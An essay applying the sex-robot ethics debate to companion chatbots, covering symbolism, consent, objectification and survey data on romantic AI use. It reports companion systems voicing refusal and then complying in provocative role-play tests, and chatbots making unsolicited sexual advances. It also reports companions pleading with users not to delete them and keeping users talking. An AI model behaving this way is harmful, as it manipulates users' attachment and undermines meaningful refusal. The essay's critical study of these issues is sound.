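# Lessons from the Sex Robot Ethics Debate for Companion Chatbot Design

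## Sex robots, companion chatbots and how they differ

A sex robot is a humanlike machine made for sex that can move or respond to some degree, unlike a sex doll, which is a lifelike figure that does neither. A companion chatbot, or companion, is a conversational AI product offered or used as a friend or as a romantic or sexual partner. Although hardly anyone owned a sex robot, from about 2007 philosophers, feminist critics and sexologists argued over whether the robots present women as things, what they teach about consent, and whether they would comfort lonely people or isolate them further. Companions raise much the same questions and have millions of users, but they differ enough from sex robots that some of the old arguments don't apply well to them.

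### The machines and the debate

The debate started from a forecast by David Levy, a writer on artificial intelligence who published *Love and Sex with Robots* in 2007. *Living in the Age of the Automatic Sweetheart* (Stone, 2022) recounts that Levy expected sex with robots to be completely normal by 2050.

In 2010 TrueCompanion unveiled Roxxxy at an adult-entertainment trade show in Las Vegas and billed it as the world's first sex robot. The basic model, at $2,995, could produce "sex talk". A $9,995 version came with preset personalities such as "Wild Wendy" and "Frigid Farah". It could swivel its head and move parts of its face, but it could not walk or move its limbs. In *Should We Be Thinking About Sex Robots?*, the philosopher John Danaher (2017) looked for buyers seven years after the launch but found none. David Levy had by then written an article disputing the maker's claims.

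Dolls, by contrast, were already being sold commercially. Abyss Creations, which opened in 1995, sold its silicone RealDolls for more than $5,000 each, and its founder, Matt McMullen, said that fewer than 10% of its customers were women. When Danaher wrote, McMullen was developing a talking head with an AI personality and had no plans to add moving limbs. Because so few robots were in use, researchers interested in owners mostly had to study people who owned dolls.

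Danaher also supplied the definition that most of his fellow contributors accepted. He defined a sex robot as an artificial entity that people use for sexual stimulation and release, with a humanlike form, humanlike movement or behaviour, and some artificial intelligence, even if only enough for a preset response. He left open whether it needs a physical body. Someone who had sex with a virtual character through a headset and touch devices would count as using a sex robot. A companion that only exchanges text falls outside the definition because it has no humanlike appearance, while one with an animated avatar comes close to meeting it.

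Organised opposition began in 2015, when Kathleen Richardson started the Campaign Against Sex Robots, arguing that the machines copy the relationship between a buyer and a prostitute. In 2017 MIT Press published *Robot Sex: Social and Ethical Implications*, a collection edited by Danaher and Neil McArthur. Danaher's opening chapter groups the ethical issues by who could benefit or be harmed: the robots, their users, or society. He considered the robots' interests the most speculative, and most later writers have left them aside. Stone found that the debate had come to focus mainly on how robots represent sex between people. By 2022 the literature was too large for him to cite in full, and its contributors still did not agree on what the questions were. The robots had changed less than the literature. Stone put the price of most sex robots at $5,000 to $15,000, and of a fully customised one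 at $30,000 to $60,000.

The best-known manufacturer has since changed its pitch. In *Rebranding Sex Robots* (2025), Masterson and Robert traced the change through 86 press releases, interviews and web pages from Realbotix, the robotics business that grew out of RealDoll. In July 2024, Tokens.com merged with Realbotix and took its name. The new chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, talks about a loneliness epidemic and markets the robots to museums, nursing homes and theme parks. A full-body model costs $175,000. Its arms and face move, but it cannot stand or walk. The face comes off so that the owner can fit another character, and the company provides the AI by subscription. Kiguel has not given up on romance, and he cites the company's openness to adult content as an advantage over other AI platforms. Masterson and Robert studied publicity, so their paper shows how the company wants investors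 and customers to see it, not what buyers do with the robots. Still, apart from the robot body, a customisable personality on subscription is close to what companion apps sell.

### How a companion chatbot works

A companion chatbot is built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The provider or the user adds a persona, which is a set of written instructions giving the character a name, a temperament and a role, such as girlfriend or husband. The model processes these instructions and the recent conversation each time it replies. On its own it retains nothing between sessions, so many products add a memory that stores facts from earlier chats and gives them to the model when they seem relevant. Some products also offer a voice, an avatar or generated pictures. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo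 and Razi, 2026) stresses how much the exchange also depends on the platform's rules, its content filters, updates to the model and what a subscription includes.

People do not need a specialised app to form a relationship with an AI. A questionnaire in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) asked people in AI relationships which systems they used, with options including dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and models run on users' own computers. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults with a current or past AI romance for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), and six of them had used a general assistant for it.

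Elaborate customisation is also less common than the advertising for these products might suggest. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of Americans who use chatbots for personal or social purposes. Of these users, 19% had named their chatbot, 16% had customised its personality and 16% had assigned it a gender. Two thirds communicated mostly by text.

### How common romantic use is

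Published figures range from about 2% to about 19% of American adults, and most of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions asked and the people surveyed.

The low figure comes from the Elon survey, for which YouGov screened about 4,000 online adults in May 2026. The survey classed 27% of them as "AI companion users", a group that includes people who use a chatbot only for amusement. In the detailed tables, Rainie and Husser (2026) report that 9% of this group had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months (11% of the men and 6% of the women). That is about 2.4% of online adults, or roughly six million people. Romantic chat was one of the qualifying uses, so the screening should not have missed many people who do it. A Pew Research Center chart, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows that a similar share of US adults, 4%, ever use chatbots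 for companionship of any kind, and that 10% ever use them for emotional support or advice.

Young people report more use of AI companions. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen per cent said they often chatted with an AI romantic companion (17.7% of the men and 13.0% of the women), and another 34% had at least tried it. Married respondents reported more use than those who were dating. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it.

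In the same survey, the heaviest users, 9% of the sample, often both chatted and role-played with a companion. After adjusting for age, sex, education and a few other traits, the researchers estimated that this group had a 28% chance of a highly stable relationship, compared with 42% for everyone else. The heaviest users were also less likely to have good communication. They were somewhat more likely to be highly satisfied, but only because of their answers about physical intimacy. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the companion use or the relationship problems came first.

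The 15% is not a reliable estimate of the national rate, because everyone in the sample had a partner. Respondents also came from commercial online panels filled to quotas for sex, region and race, not from a random sample. The definition of a romantic companion included systems that simulate "emotional" relationships. The survey did not define "often" for respondents, and the researchers guess that it means at least monthly. The report also gives two figures for the share of regular users who find it easier to discuss feelings with the companion, 68% in the summary and 88% in the body. Its publishers, the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, exist partly to promote marriage. That is no reason to discard the data, but it is relevant to the report's description of companions as "counterfeit".

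Other surveys give both higher and lower figures. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. The Elon figures imply a rate of only about 4% among online adults aged 18 to 44 over six months. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 19% of US adults had used AI for romantic or sexual purposes. Chen and Hiniker mention a poll in which about one in five high school students reported an AI romance, but the question covered "they or someone they knew", so many students could have reported the same romance.

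In November, Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that Gallup had surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and a third said they had used AI as a companion. This is the newest large survey, but it does not separate romantic use from other companionship. Even the lowest figure for romantic use represents far more people than have ever owned a sex robot.

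### Differences that affect the arguments

Seven differences between the two technologies bear on whether an argument about one holds for the other.

- A companion has no body. Stone, drawing on Danaher, suggests that sex robots may shape behaviour more than pornography does because the user physically rehearses the act. A text conversation involves no such rehearsal.
- It is cheap and reaches a mass market. ChatGPT, which has a free version, was the most common platform among the users in *Secret Soulmates*. A small average effect, good or bad, could therefore matter a great deal in total.
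- Its language is open-ended. Roxxxy played preset lines, whereas a language model composes a new reply to anything the user types. What a companion conveys about women or about sex depends on the persona, the filters and the user's own prompts, and can change within a single evening.
- It can start a conversation. A doll stays where its owner left it, but an app can send the first message or turn an innocent chat sexual. Chang and colleagues cite analyses of user reviews that describe unsolicited sexual behaviour by chatbots.
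- The provider can change it from a distance. Chang and colleagues examined 3,383 Reddit posts about AI romances from 2017 to 2025 and found the discussion moving away from intimacy and towards platform rules and technical problems. Chen and Hiniker cite research in which users experienced the withdrawal of a model as the death of someone irreplaceable. People who run a model on their own computer escape this risk.
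- The provider's income depends on continued use. A doll maker has its money once the doll ships, while a subscription business loses revenue when a customer drifts away. Willoughby and colleagues go further and assert that companies design companions to produce compulsive attachment, which their survey did not test. In the Elon survey 27% said their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. That is an impression, though a common one.
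- Many users are women. The Elon figures imply that women make up about a third of those who use AI for romantic chat, though that estimate rests on only about 90 people. In *Secret Soulmates* the gap between men and women was under five percentage points. An argument that takes for granted a male user and a female figure may describe a large part of companion use, but it cannot describe all of it.

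Realbotix is a partial exception to these differences, since a robot with subscription AI shares a chatbot's open-ended language and dependence on a provider. Companion chatbots differ most from the dolls and robots that people were arguing about in 2017.

### Testing whether an argument transfers

An argument about sex robots transfers to companions if its premises remain true or well supported when "companion chatbot" replaces "sex robot". Three questions, put to each premise in turn, go most of the way to deciding that:

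1. Which feature of sex robots does the premise rely on?
2. Do companions have that feature?
3. Is there evidence from companions themselves?

The third is needed because a premise can pass the other two and still be a guess. Much of the original debate was about machines that had no users, and findings about doll owners, who are few and mostly male, may not hold for companion chatbot users.

In Stone's survey of the debate, the claim that a sex robot "cannot say no" appears in the work of Sinziana Gutiu, who objects that the user has total control over the encounter, and of Robert Sparrow, who objects that the robot represents women as having no right to consent. The claim could mean that the machine cannot produce a refusal, or that any refusal it produces would not affect what happens next. Even for robots, the inability to produce a refusal is a design choice, since other writers have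 proposed models that sometimes decline.

Companion chatbots can refuse, since a language model can write "no" as easily as "yes". Whether the refusal makes a difference depends on where it comes from. A provider's filter can end a sexual scene whether the user likes it or not, but if only the character objects, the user can often argue, rewrite the persona or take the same scenario to another product.

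Chang and colleagues cite tests in which researchers gave companion systems intimate role-play scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. The systems often stated their opposition to an act and then went along with it, which researchers call performative refusal. These tests show how the systems behave under pressure, but not how often ordinary users encounter this behaviour. The claim that companions "cannot say no" is therefore false as it stands, but there is some support for the weaker claim that their "no" often fails to stop anything. An argument that needs only the weaker claim can still succeed.

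## The argument from bad symbols to bad consequences

Most people who wrote about sex robots agreed that nobody can wrong the robot itself, because it has no inner life, so critics had to locate the wrong somewhere else. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, uses a scene from the television series *Humans* as an example. At a teenagers' party, a boy switches off a female-looking robot that serves the drinks and tells his friends he is going to drag her upstairs for sex. A girl asks whether they would knock out a real woman and do the same, and the boy and his friends drop the plan. Since the robot can't be the victim, Danaher takes the girl's objection to concern what the act stands for and what might follow from allowing it.

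### The structure Danaher found

He saw the same pair of worries beneath most of the published objections, although few of their proponents put it that way. He set them out as an argument:

1. Sex robots represent, or will represent, bad sexual norms (the symbolic claim).
2. If they do, then developing or using them will have bad consequences (the consequential claim).
3. So developing or using them will have bad consequences, and we should probably do something about it (the warning conclusion).

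Only the first half of the conclusion follows from the premises, which concern what the robots represent and cause, not what anyone ought to do. To support the second half, a critic would have to add that the harms outweigh any good the robots do, and that some particular measure would reduce those harms without unacceptable drawbacks. Danaher left this gap in the argument because most people who make it want some kind of action.

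The missing steps are substantial. In an earlier post carried by the IEET, a technology ethics think tank, Danaher took up the philosopher Anders Sandberg's question of how tight the causal link is, even if sex robots contribute to a worse climate for women, and whether some other policy would do more good. Danaher, Sandberg and Brian Earp also argued that a general campaign against sex robots is hard to defend without a highly conservative view of sex, which the campaigners would probably find unpalatable.

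### Gutiu's version

Sinziana Gutiu, a Canadian lawyer, gives the most extensive consent-based version of the argument. In *The Roboticization of Consent* (2016), she objects that consent is irrelevant to a machine that cannot decline, criticise or become dissatisfied with its user. She presumes that makers will aim most sex robots at heterosexual men and model them on a stereotypically ideal woman. As Danaher recounts, she supports this with old stories about men who build perfect partners, and with existing robots in female form, such as Actroid DER and Repliee Q2. Neither was built for sex, but both look like thin, attractive young women, and exhibitors dressed one in a short denim skirt and the other in a short leather dress.

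In her view, sexual use makes the symbolism worse. The robot becomes an "ever-consenting" partner under the user's full control, so he never has to talk, compromise or show respect.

Gutiu expects this to harm women first. Reformers had been pushing for affirmative consent, the standard under which sex is permissible only after a clear, positive signal. A partner who is always willing teaches the opposite lesson, that "only no means no", and some users may act on it with real women. She also expects harm to the users, who could absorb these norms through repetition or withdraw from other people altogether. She argues that a man whose machine meets his exact needs has little reason to go back to a world where someone might reject him. Danaher notices some tension between the predictions of mistreatment and withdrawal. Someone who has given up on human partners has fewer chances to mistreat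 one, though different users could respond differently.

She would regulate the design of sex robots rather than ban them, and would let injured people sue, including someone whose marriage broke up after their partner began using a robot. Richardson also argues from bad symbols to bad consequences when she compares sex robots with prostitution.

### How a thing can carry a bad meaning without a victim

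Danaher draws on the philosopher Andrew Sneddon to explain why what an object represents could matter even if nobody gets hurt. Sneddon holds that a symbol needs an object, an interpreter who takes the object to stand for something, and a ground that supports the interpretation. *Understanding Symbolic Value* (2015), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of a painting on his wall. It stands for the city of Galway because it looks like Galway. It also stands for the affection of the person who bought it, and the ground for that is how it came to be there.

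Gutiu's objection doesn't depend on anyone intending to send a message. A robot's resemblance to a woman is enough to support it, and the intentions of makers and buyers add further support. A robot maker therefore can't answer the objection just by insisting that the company meant nothing by the design.

A symbol usually takes its value from what it represents. In Sneddon's example, someone who defaces a statue commemorating women's suffrage shows contempt for that victory, even though the statue feels nothing. Sneddon calls this value relational. A racial slur, for instance, is bad because of the relationship it expresses between the speaker and a group, whereas a harm happens to an individual. Some philosophers suspect that symbolic value is an illusion. Davis (2019), in *Symbolic Values*, replies that their arguments either prove too much or presuppose that some symbols matter.

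With this account in hand, Danaher grants the symbolic claim for at least some sex robots, and perhaps many. His resistance comes afterwards.

### Removing the symbol or reforming its meaning

Danaher first replies that the bad symbolism is removable. A designer could give the robot an ordinary body and have it sometimes decline and otherwise signal agreement clearly. Regulators could require these features.

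His post for the IEET was less confident. People may want a sex robot because it is always willing, and there would be little point in making one that could refuse as freely as a person, since there are already plenty of people. That seems right, and it limits the reply, because a company can drop the porn-star body and still have a product, but constant availability is much closer to what the customer pays for. Refusal isn't always an improvement either. *Robots rape and representation* argues that it would be unethical to design realistic female robots to refuse sex in order to serve rape fantasies, and Mulert (2025), in *Contextual negation by moral opposition*, argues that no context could make using such robots permissible.

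The second reply is that the symbolism can be reformed, because meanings differ between cultures and change over time. Among the Merina of Madagascar, a husband pays his wife after sex as a sign of respect. Herodotus describes Greeks who burned their dead to honour them and Callatians who ate theirs for the same reason, with each group appalled by the other's custom. The Fore of Papua New Guinea also ate their dead out of respect, until it turned out that the practice spread a prion disease. Danaher argues that they then had strong moral reasons to change what counted as respect. He concludes that consequences should also decide whether the symbolism of sex robots ought to change. If the robots do more good than harm, people may have reason to stop seeing them as an insult to women.

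The Fore example gives Danaher's argument less support than it needs. The Fore gave up a practice that had a good meaning but terrible effects. Danaher imagines keeping a practice with a bad meaning because its effects are good, which requires a great many people to change how they see it. A company can alter a robot's face, but it can't decide how women will interpret the robot. And if Davis is right that symbols matter in themselves, good consequences would have to outweigh the bad meaning, because they would not cancel it.

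Still, both replies make the argument depend on the claim about consequences, and in 2017 Danaher had no data on it. The nearest comparison was pornography, where researchers disagreed even about the direction of the effect after thousands of studies. In a talk that IEET published as *Symbols and their Consequences in the Sex Robot Debate*, he said that this uncertainty makes people rely on their basic values, whether liberty, a willingness to experiment, or caution.

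### Do companions represent bad sexual norms?

Gutiu's symbolic claim relies on a stereotyped female figure, a male user and a partner who never refuses. The last feature applies less strongly to companion chatbots, which often state refusals, though these have no effect. The first two fit some products much better than others.

The stereotyped figure is easy to find in companion apps. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five popular apps with a fixed script and annotated what appeared on the screen. They counted 55 instances of stereotyping or erotica. Linky, which has a large marketplace of characters, accounted for 33 of them, mostly sexualised depictions of women, while Replika had two. The tester had registered as a man who wanted to chat with women, which may have raised the count, although such material began to appear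 before the tester stated a preference. Another app, Paradot, charged more for white skin tones than for any others, and that price can easily be read as ranking white skin above the rest, whatever the reason for it.

A persona can also carry a stereotype that nobody wrote into it. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models personas that specified only race, gender, age and income, then had them complete a questionnaire on submissive behaviour, scored from 16 to 80. With age and income held equal, a white woman scored about 3 to 4 points higher than a white man, depending on the model, and an Asian woman about 7 to 13 points higher than a white man. The second gap recalls Gutiu's complaint about robots modelled on young Asian women. The gender gap alone is modest, and smaller than the gap between low-income and middle-income personas. The models were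 also general-purpose, and answering a questionnaire differs from flirting with a user over a long period. But the result shows that a user who specifies only "woman" may get a slightly more deferential persona.

Gutiu's picture fits worst in its assumption of a male user. Some women who use companions describe them as far from submissive. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) reports interviews with Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, one of whom compared him to "a domineering CEO". A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) told her companion, which was based on a character from a book, that she was going to put on a dress and go to a party. It told her not to wear the dress. Another woman's companion grew so suspicious of her real boyfriend that she began calling the boyfriend her best friend.

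These characters also represent a bad norm, in their case that jealousy and control are part of love. So the symbolic claim applies to some companions, but with different content. The meaning of such a character is also more open to dispute than Roxxxy's, because the user often supplies part of it. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) covered 2.1 million characters made by users, with themes that ranged from toxic relationships and arranged marriages to role-play about gender expression. The researchers thought that one pattern in this material could subtly reinforce gender roles. Someone who writes a possessive lover may be learning to find possessiveness normal or may just like melodrama, and the text of the persona would look the same in both cases.

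An AI boyfriend can also be read as a complaint about how men behave, which reverses Gutiu's reading. One of the women in *Fast-Food Intimacy* explained the popularity of companions among women by saying that "society is unfriendly to women". Danaher expected that changing the meaning of a sex robot might take a distant future culture, but a rival meaning is already available for companions.

### Easier to remove, harder to see

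Danaher's first reply is stronger for companions than it was for robots, because a provider can change every copy of a companion overnight. In September 2023 Meta introduced AI profiles on its social networks, including Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who talked about her mother's collard greens. According to Wang and colleagues, the profiles went viral in 2025, critics called Liv a caricature of Black culture, and Meta shut the profiles down.

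But Liv was public, and the outcry still took more than a year to come. Only the user sees a persona in a private chat. Researchers can inspect app stores, marketplaces and default settings, but they can't see most of the conversations, and what users say in public is a poor guide to them. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships in Reddit's companion communities. The study notes that some forums prohibit explicit material and that users may choose not to discuss the subject, so the figure can't show how common such role-play is.

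Customers can also resist removal. When Replika took out erotic role-play, many users felt a loss and the company reversed the decision. The posts that Chang and colleagues collected include complaints about characters deleted without warning and moderation rules that users could not understand. A provider that can remove a stereotype can also add one, through an update that nobody outside the company reviews.

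On balance, bad symbolism is harder to find in companion chatbots than in sex robots, but easier to remove once found. Providers can most easily correct what they supply to every user: avatars, advertising, featured characters, and the personality a model adopts when the user has specified very little. Wang and colleagues' questionnaire is an easy way to check that personality. A provider could inspect what users write for themselves only by reading intimate conversations, which many users would consider worse than the symbolism.

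Privacy also affects the claim about consequences. The social harm Gutiu described depended partly on the visible acceptance of sex robots, which would send a public message about women. A private conversation sends no such message, although Linky's storefront does. Private use could therefore cause this harm only through users, who might carry habits or expectations over to other people. This claim is narrower than Gutiu's, but researchers can test it.

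### Was the release of companions an acceptable experiment?

Because nobody could predict the effects of sex robots, Danaher proposed introducing them as a deliberate social experiment. He took the idea from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: people can still change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, it is too entrenched to change. Van de Poel argues that better forecasting can only partly solve this problem, so society should introduce new technology gradually, watch what happens, and keep the ability to correct it.

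To work out when such an experiment is acceptable, he adapted sixteen conditions from three codes of research ethics (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule). He thought informed consent from each person would not work on its own, because it would give everyone affected a veto and because the information people need about a new technology may not exist yet. His conditions instead require, among other things, monitoring, deliberate scaling up, informed users, approval by a democratically legitimate body, a right to withdraw, and extra protection for vulnerable people. They are duties that stronger moral reasons can override, and he warned against using them as a checklist.

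Danaher applied conditions for ethical experiments to sex robots. He said makers should learn how the robots affect users before general release, and then track early customers under strict privacy rules. He doubted that majority approval was practical or even desirable. He also couldn't see how people affected by the robots' symbolism, most of whom would never own one, could withdraw from the experiment.

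Companion chatbots reached the public very differently, and their record on deliberate scaling is poor. Rauh and colleagues cite figures showing 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. Nobody controlled this growth in order to learn from it. Vulnerable people were part of the experiment from early on. Rauh and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly.

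Users did not get good information either. Across the five apps, Rauh and colleagues recorded 87 cases of unclear, missing, late, false or misleading information, such as claims that a character had "infinite" memory. Much of this concerned prices and features. Users would also need to know what months of use might do to them, but for much of that period nobody could have told them.

Users can withdraw by deleting the app, but when the researchers told the companions they were about to do so, most expressed sadness or asked for a reason, and Nomi's reply began "Wait, please don't go!" These were single messages, so they don't show how often companions respond this way or whether it stops users from leaving. People who never use companions but whose partner or child does still have no way to opt out, as in Danaher's account.

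Much of the monitoring has come from outsiders who read what users choose to post. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), for instance, used user reviews of Replika. Providers of hosted companions can monitor far more easily because the conversations run through their systems, but monitoring by providers also poses the greatest threat to privacy. Outsiders will find it hard to judge what providers tested before release.

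The companies do better on two conditions. It was reasonable to expect some benefit, if only company for people who had little. A provider can also adapt or stop the product years after launch, which seems to ease Collingridge's dilemma. But Replika's reversal suggests that this helps less than one might hope, because by then users are attached and stopping the experiment can itself hurt them. In medicine, the Helsinki Declaration provides for participants to keep access to a treatment after a trial ends. Van de Poel folded this requirement into a general condition about sharing benefits and burdens fairly, but for companions it would have been better to keep the more specific rule.

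The mass release of companion chatbots fell well short of the standards Danaher endorsed, most clearly on scaling, information and the protection of the young. That doesn't show that companions are harmful, just as breaking the rules of a drug trial doesn't show that the drug is bad. The problem is mainly that their effects are now harder to study. A staged release would have let researchers compare people who had a companion with people who wanted one but couldn't yet get it. Instead, researchers must often compare people who chose a companion with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

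## Whether companions objectify women

The symbolic-consequences argument depends on what people do after using a companion. Other critics hold that a companion can wrong women even if no user behaves worse, because the product itself treats women as things. If they are right, the lack of data on users' behaviour matters much less.

### What objectification is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* roughly defines objectification as seeing or treating a person, usually a woman, as an object. That covers a great deal. In *Objectification* (1995), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum separated seven things people may mean by it:

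- Instrumentality: treating someone as a tool. A man courts his boss's daughter only to get a promotion.
- Denial of autonomy: treating someone as unable to run her own life. A husband decides which job his wife may take.
- Inertness: treating someone as unable to act. A car company stands a woman beside its new model as decoration.
- Fungibility: treating someone as interchangeable with others. A man whose date cancels sends the same message to the next woman on his list.
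- Violability: treating someone as having no boundaries that others must respect. A passenger gropes a stranger on a crowded train.
- Ownership: treating someone as property. A family sells a daughter into marriage.
- Denial of subjectivity: treating someone's feelings as if they didn't count. A man never wonders whether his partner is enjoying sex.

Nussbaum doesn't say how many of these features it takes to count as objectification, because she thinks the word's ordinary use is too unclear to decide that. Some of the features can also be present without the others. A ballpoint pen is a tool that any other pen can replace, while a Monet has an owner and no will of its own, but nobody would swap it for just any painting or think it all right to smash it. Parents deny small children autonomy without using them as tools.

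Using someone isn't always wrong either. Nussbaum's example is resting her head on her lover's stomach as if it were a pillow. She sees nothing bad in this if he agrees or wouldn't mind, if it doesn't hurt him, and if she generally treats him as more than a pillow. Using someone becomes a problem when one person treats another only or mainly as a tool.

Subordination is different again because it ranks one group below another. The feminist writers Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin connect it to objectification. In their view, men learn to find domination exciting and women learn to find being dominated exciting, so it is mostly men who objectify women, and this keeps women in a lower position. But objectification and subordination can each occur without the other. Nussbaum's literary examples include Molly Bloom in *Ulysses*, who reduces her lover to the size of his penis without lowering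 the standing of men. A law that bars women from voting subordinates them without treating any of them as interchangeable or for sale.

Nussbaum also says that treating things as objects is not objectification. A sex robot is a thing, and companions are usually assumed to be things too. Anyone who says these products objectify therefore has to identify a person whom the products treat as a thing.

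### Richardson's comparison with prostitution

Kathleen Richardson is concerned first with women who sell sex. ISPR's *Professor Kathleen Richardson on ethical problems with sex robots* (2017) describes her as inspired by the antislavery movement's rejection of people as property. David Levy had explicitly compared buying a sex robot with paying a prostitute. In her 2015 position paper, *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, Richardson accepts that developers are working from this model and opposes them for that reason.

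Richardson argues that in prostitution only the buyer counts as a subject, meaning someone whose feelings and point of view matter. She quotes one man who compared buying sex to "renting a girlfriend or wife" from a catalogue, and another who felt sorry for the women but wanted the sex anyway. Research she cites found that such men often assumed the woman felt whatever they wanted her to feel. She concludes that a robot modeled on this relationship will reinforce it. She answers the objection that a robot is only a machine by saying that people talk about prostitutes in much the same way, and that what matters is which human relationships designers carry over into the machine.

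Levy hoped that robots would reduce prostitution. Richardson replies that dolls and vibrators had not done so, and cites figures in which the share of men who had ever paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000. Too much else changed in that decade for the figures to show what effect dolls and vibrators had, but they don't support Levy's hope.

Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, find three faults in Richardson's case. First, the Campaign's aim is unclear. Its statements range from something close to a ban to a request that roboticists examine their consciences, and a ban needs a much stronger argument than a request does. Second, her picture of sex work is one-sided. They cite research in which only a minority of clients are violent and in which regular clients and sex workers respect each other, and they note that unpaid relationships can be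 just as unequal. Third, Levy's model doesn't bind other developers, who could design robots around better norms. They add that many customers ignore their massage therapist's feelings and nobody proposes to ban massage, so Richardson's argument wouldn't justify a ban even if she were right about prostitution.

Danaher and colleagues then look for a reason to oppose the machines as such. Stopping a killer robot directly prevents a wrong, because the robot's purpose is to kill. The harms Richardson fears from sex robots would happen only through users' later choices. They argue that an opponent looking for a direct wrong would have to find it in the sex itself, perhaps because it cannot produce children or lacks something that sex ought to involve. That is a conservative sexual ethic, and some versions of it would also condemn masturbation.

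Hancock (2020), a former associate of the Campaign, writes in *Should society accept sex robots?* that she accepted the comparison with prostitution while studying street sex work, where she saw little empathy from clients. Research on indoor and online workers changed her mind. Much of their job was conversation, company and emotional support, and a webcam performer she quotes described it as selling "your brain, not your body". Hancock thinks Richardson's comparison reduces these workers to their bodies, which is close to what Richardson objects to. She also complains that the Campaign ignores male dolls.

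Hancock doubted that AI could do the emotional part of sex work. Companion chatbots are now sold to do that part, so this difference between the worker and the machine has shrunk. Her point that sex workers have their own interests and can fight for them, even when clients ignore those interests, has held up better. When abolitionist campaigners secretly filmed inside a Sheffield strip club, the dancers marched to the town hall to defend their jobs, and the council renewed the licence.

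The dispute over sex work matters less for companions than it did for robots, because critics can describe the imbalance without settling that dispute. *Romantic Love Between Humans and AIs* (2021) grants for the sake of argument that a person and an AI could love each other, but objects that the AI lover exists only because someone programmed it, and someone else bought it, to satisfy the buyer's needs. That describes most commercial companions fairly well. A man who buys sex has to imagine that the woman feels what he would like her to feel, whereas a companion user can often write those feelings into the persona. Richardson's premise that only one side counts therefore applies to companions even without her view of prostitution, though it leaves open who is wronged.

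### Holdier and Weirich's argument

Holdier and Weirich, in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, answer that the people wronged are women outside the app. Their subject is the "AI romance system", a product such as Replika or Nomi that offers its user a romantic partner. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The product gives its user relational invulnerability, a standing immunity from romantic rejection.
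2. The product's aim is to satisfy the user and keep them engaged.
3. A partner on these terms is a tool, is interchangeable, has no will of its own and belongs to the user. These are four of Nussbaum's seven features.
4. The partner usually appears as a woman, in a society where men have long dominated women, so the product presents women as partners of this kind.
5. Presenting women this way is a kind of speech, which ranks them as inferior and permits users to treat them accordingly.
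6. The product therefore objectifies and subordinates women, even if no user's attitudes or behaviour change.

The first premise mostly holds. On Replika, a user can turn a friendship into a romance by changing a setting, without raising the subject with the chatbot. Holdier and Weirich say that consciousness would make no difference, because a conscious AI that had to accept every user would offer the same immunity. Their argument would not apply to an AI that could freely leave.

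In one awkward case, a woman interviewed for *Fast-Food Intimacy* said her AI boyfriend flirted with her and kept saying he missed her, but told her he only wanted to be friends. Users can also lose a companion through an update or a new content rule. That can hurt badly, but it isn't rejection in the relevant sense, because nobody got to know the user and decided against them.

The second premise needs a small correction, since companies aim for revenue and pleasing users is one way to get it. Still, it is easy to see how they please users, who choose a companion's name, face and personality and can complain if the result disappoints. Holdier and Weirich quote a reviewer of the app Digi who complained that it had no skin pale enough for "a true goth girl".

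The third premise follows fairly easily for products that offer this much control. The fourth is weaker. Holdier and Weirich describe the users as mostly male, but the Elon and *Secret Soulmates* surveys both found that many are women.

Many relationships also begin outside romance apps. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Of its users, 36.7% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, against 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. About 10% had begun the relationship while using the AI for something else, and only 6.5% had deliberately looked for a companion. One forum cannot represent all users. But a general assistant has no menu for designing a girlfriend, so when somebody falls in love with one, most of what Holdier and Weirich criticise comes from the user. Their argument applies much better to apps that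 companies sell as girlfriends.

The fifth premise, the most ambitious, relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. A referee who calls offside makes it count as offside, and a parent who sets a bedtime changes what a child is allowed to do. The philosopher Rae Langton used this idea in 1993 to argue that pornography subordinates women, and Holdier and Weirich adapt her argument. They argue that a romance app delivers a verdict that women are like non-player characters, who exist in a video game only to serve the player, and grants permission to treat a partner as something made to order. The app Anima, for instance, lets a user move a girlfriend along a scale from "shy" to "flirty". The chatbot itself need not be a speaker for this to work, just as a transport authority can give orders with a traffic light.

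Holdier and Weirich take especially seriously the objection that an app may have no authority to rank women, just as a fan who shouts "offside" from the stands changes nothing because a fan has no authority over the game. They offer three possible sources for an app's authority. It might come from the app's reach, as it might for Xiaoice, which had 660 million users in China by 2020 (not all of them romantic). It might come from a large technology company that promotes the app. Or it might come from the fact that nobody objects. The philosopher David Lewis observed that an unchallenged remark becomes part of what the people in a conversation take for granted, and a user who moves the slider from "shy" to "flirty" has gone along with what the slider implies.

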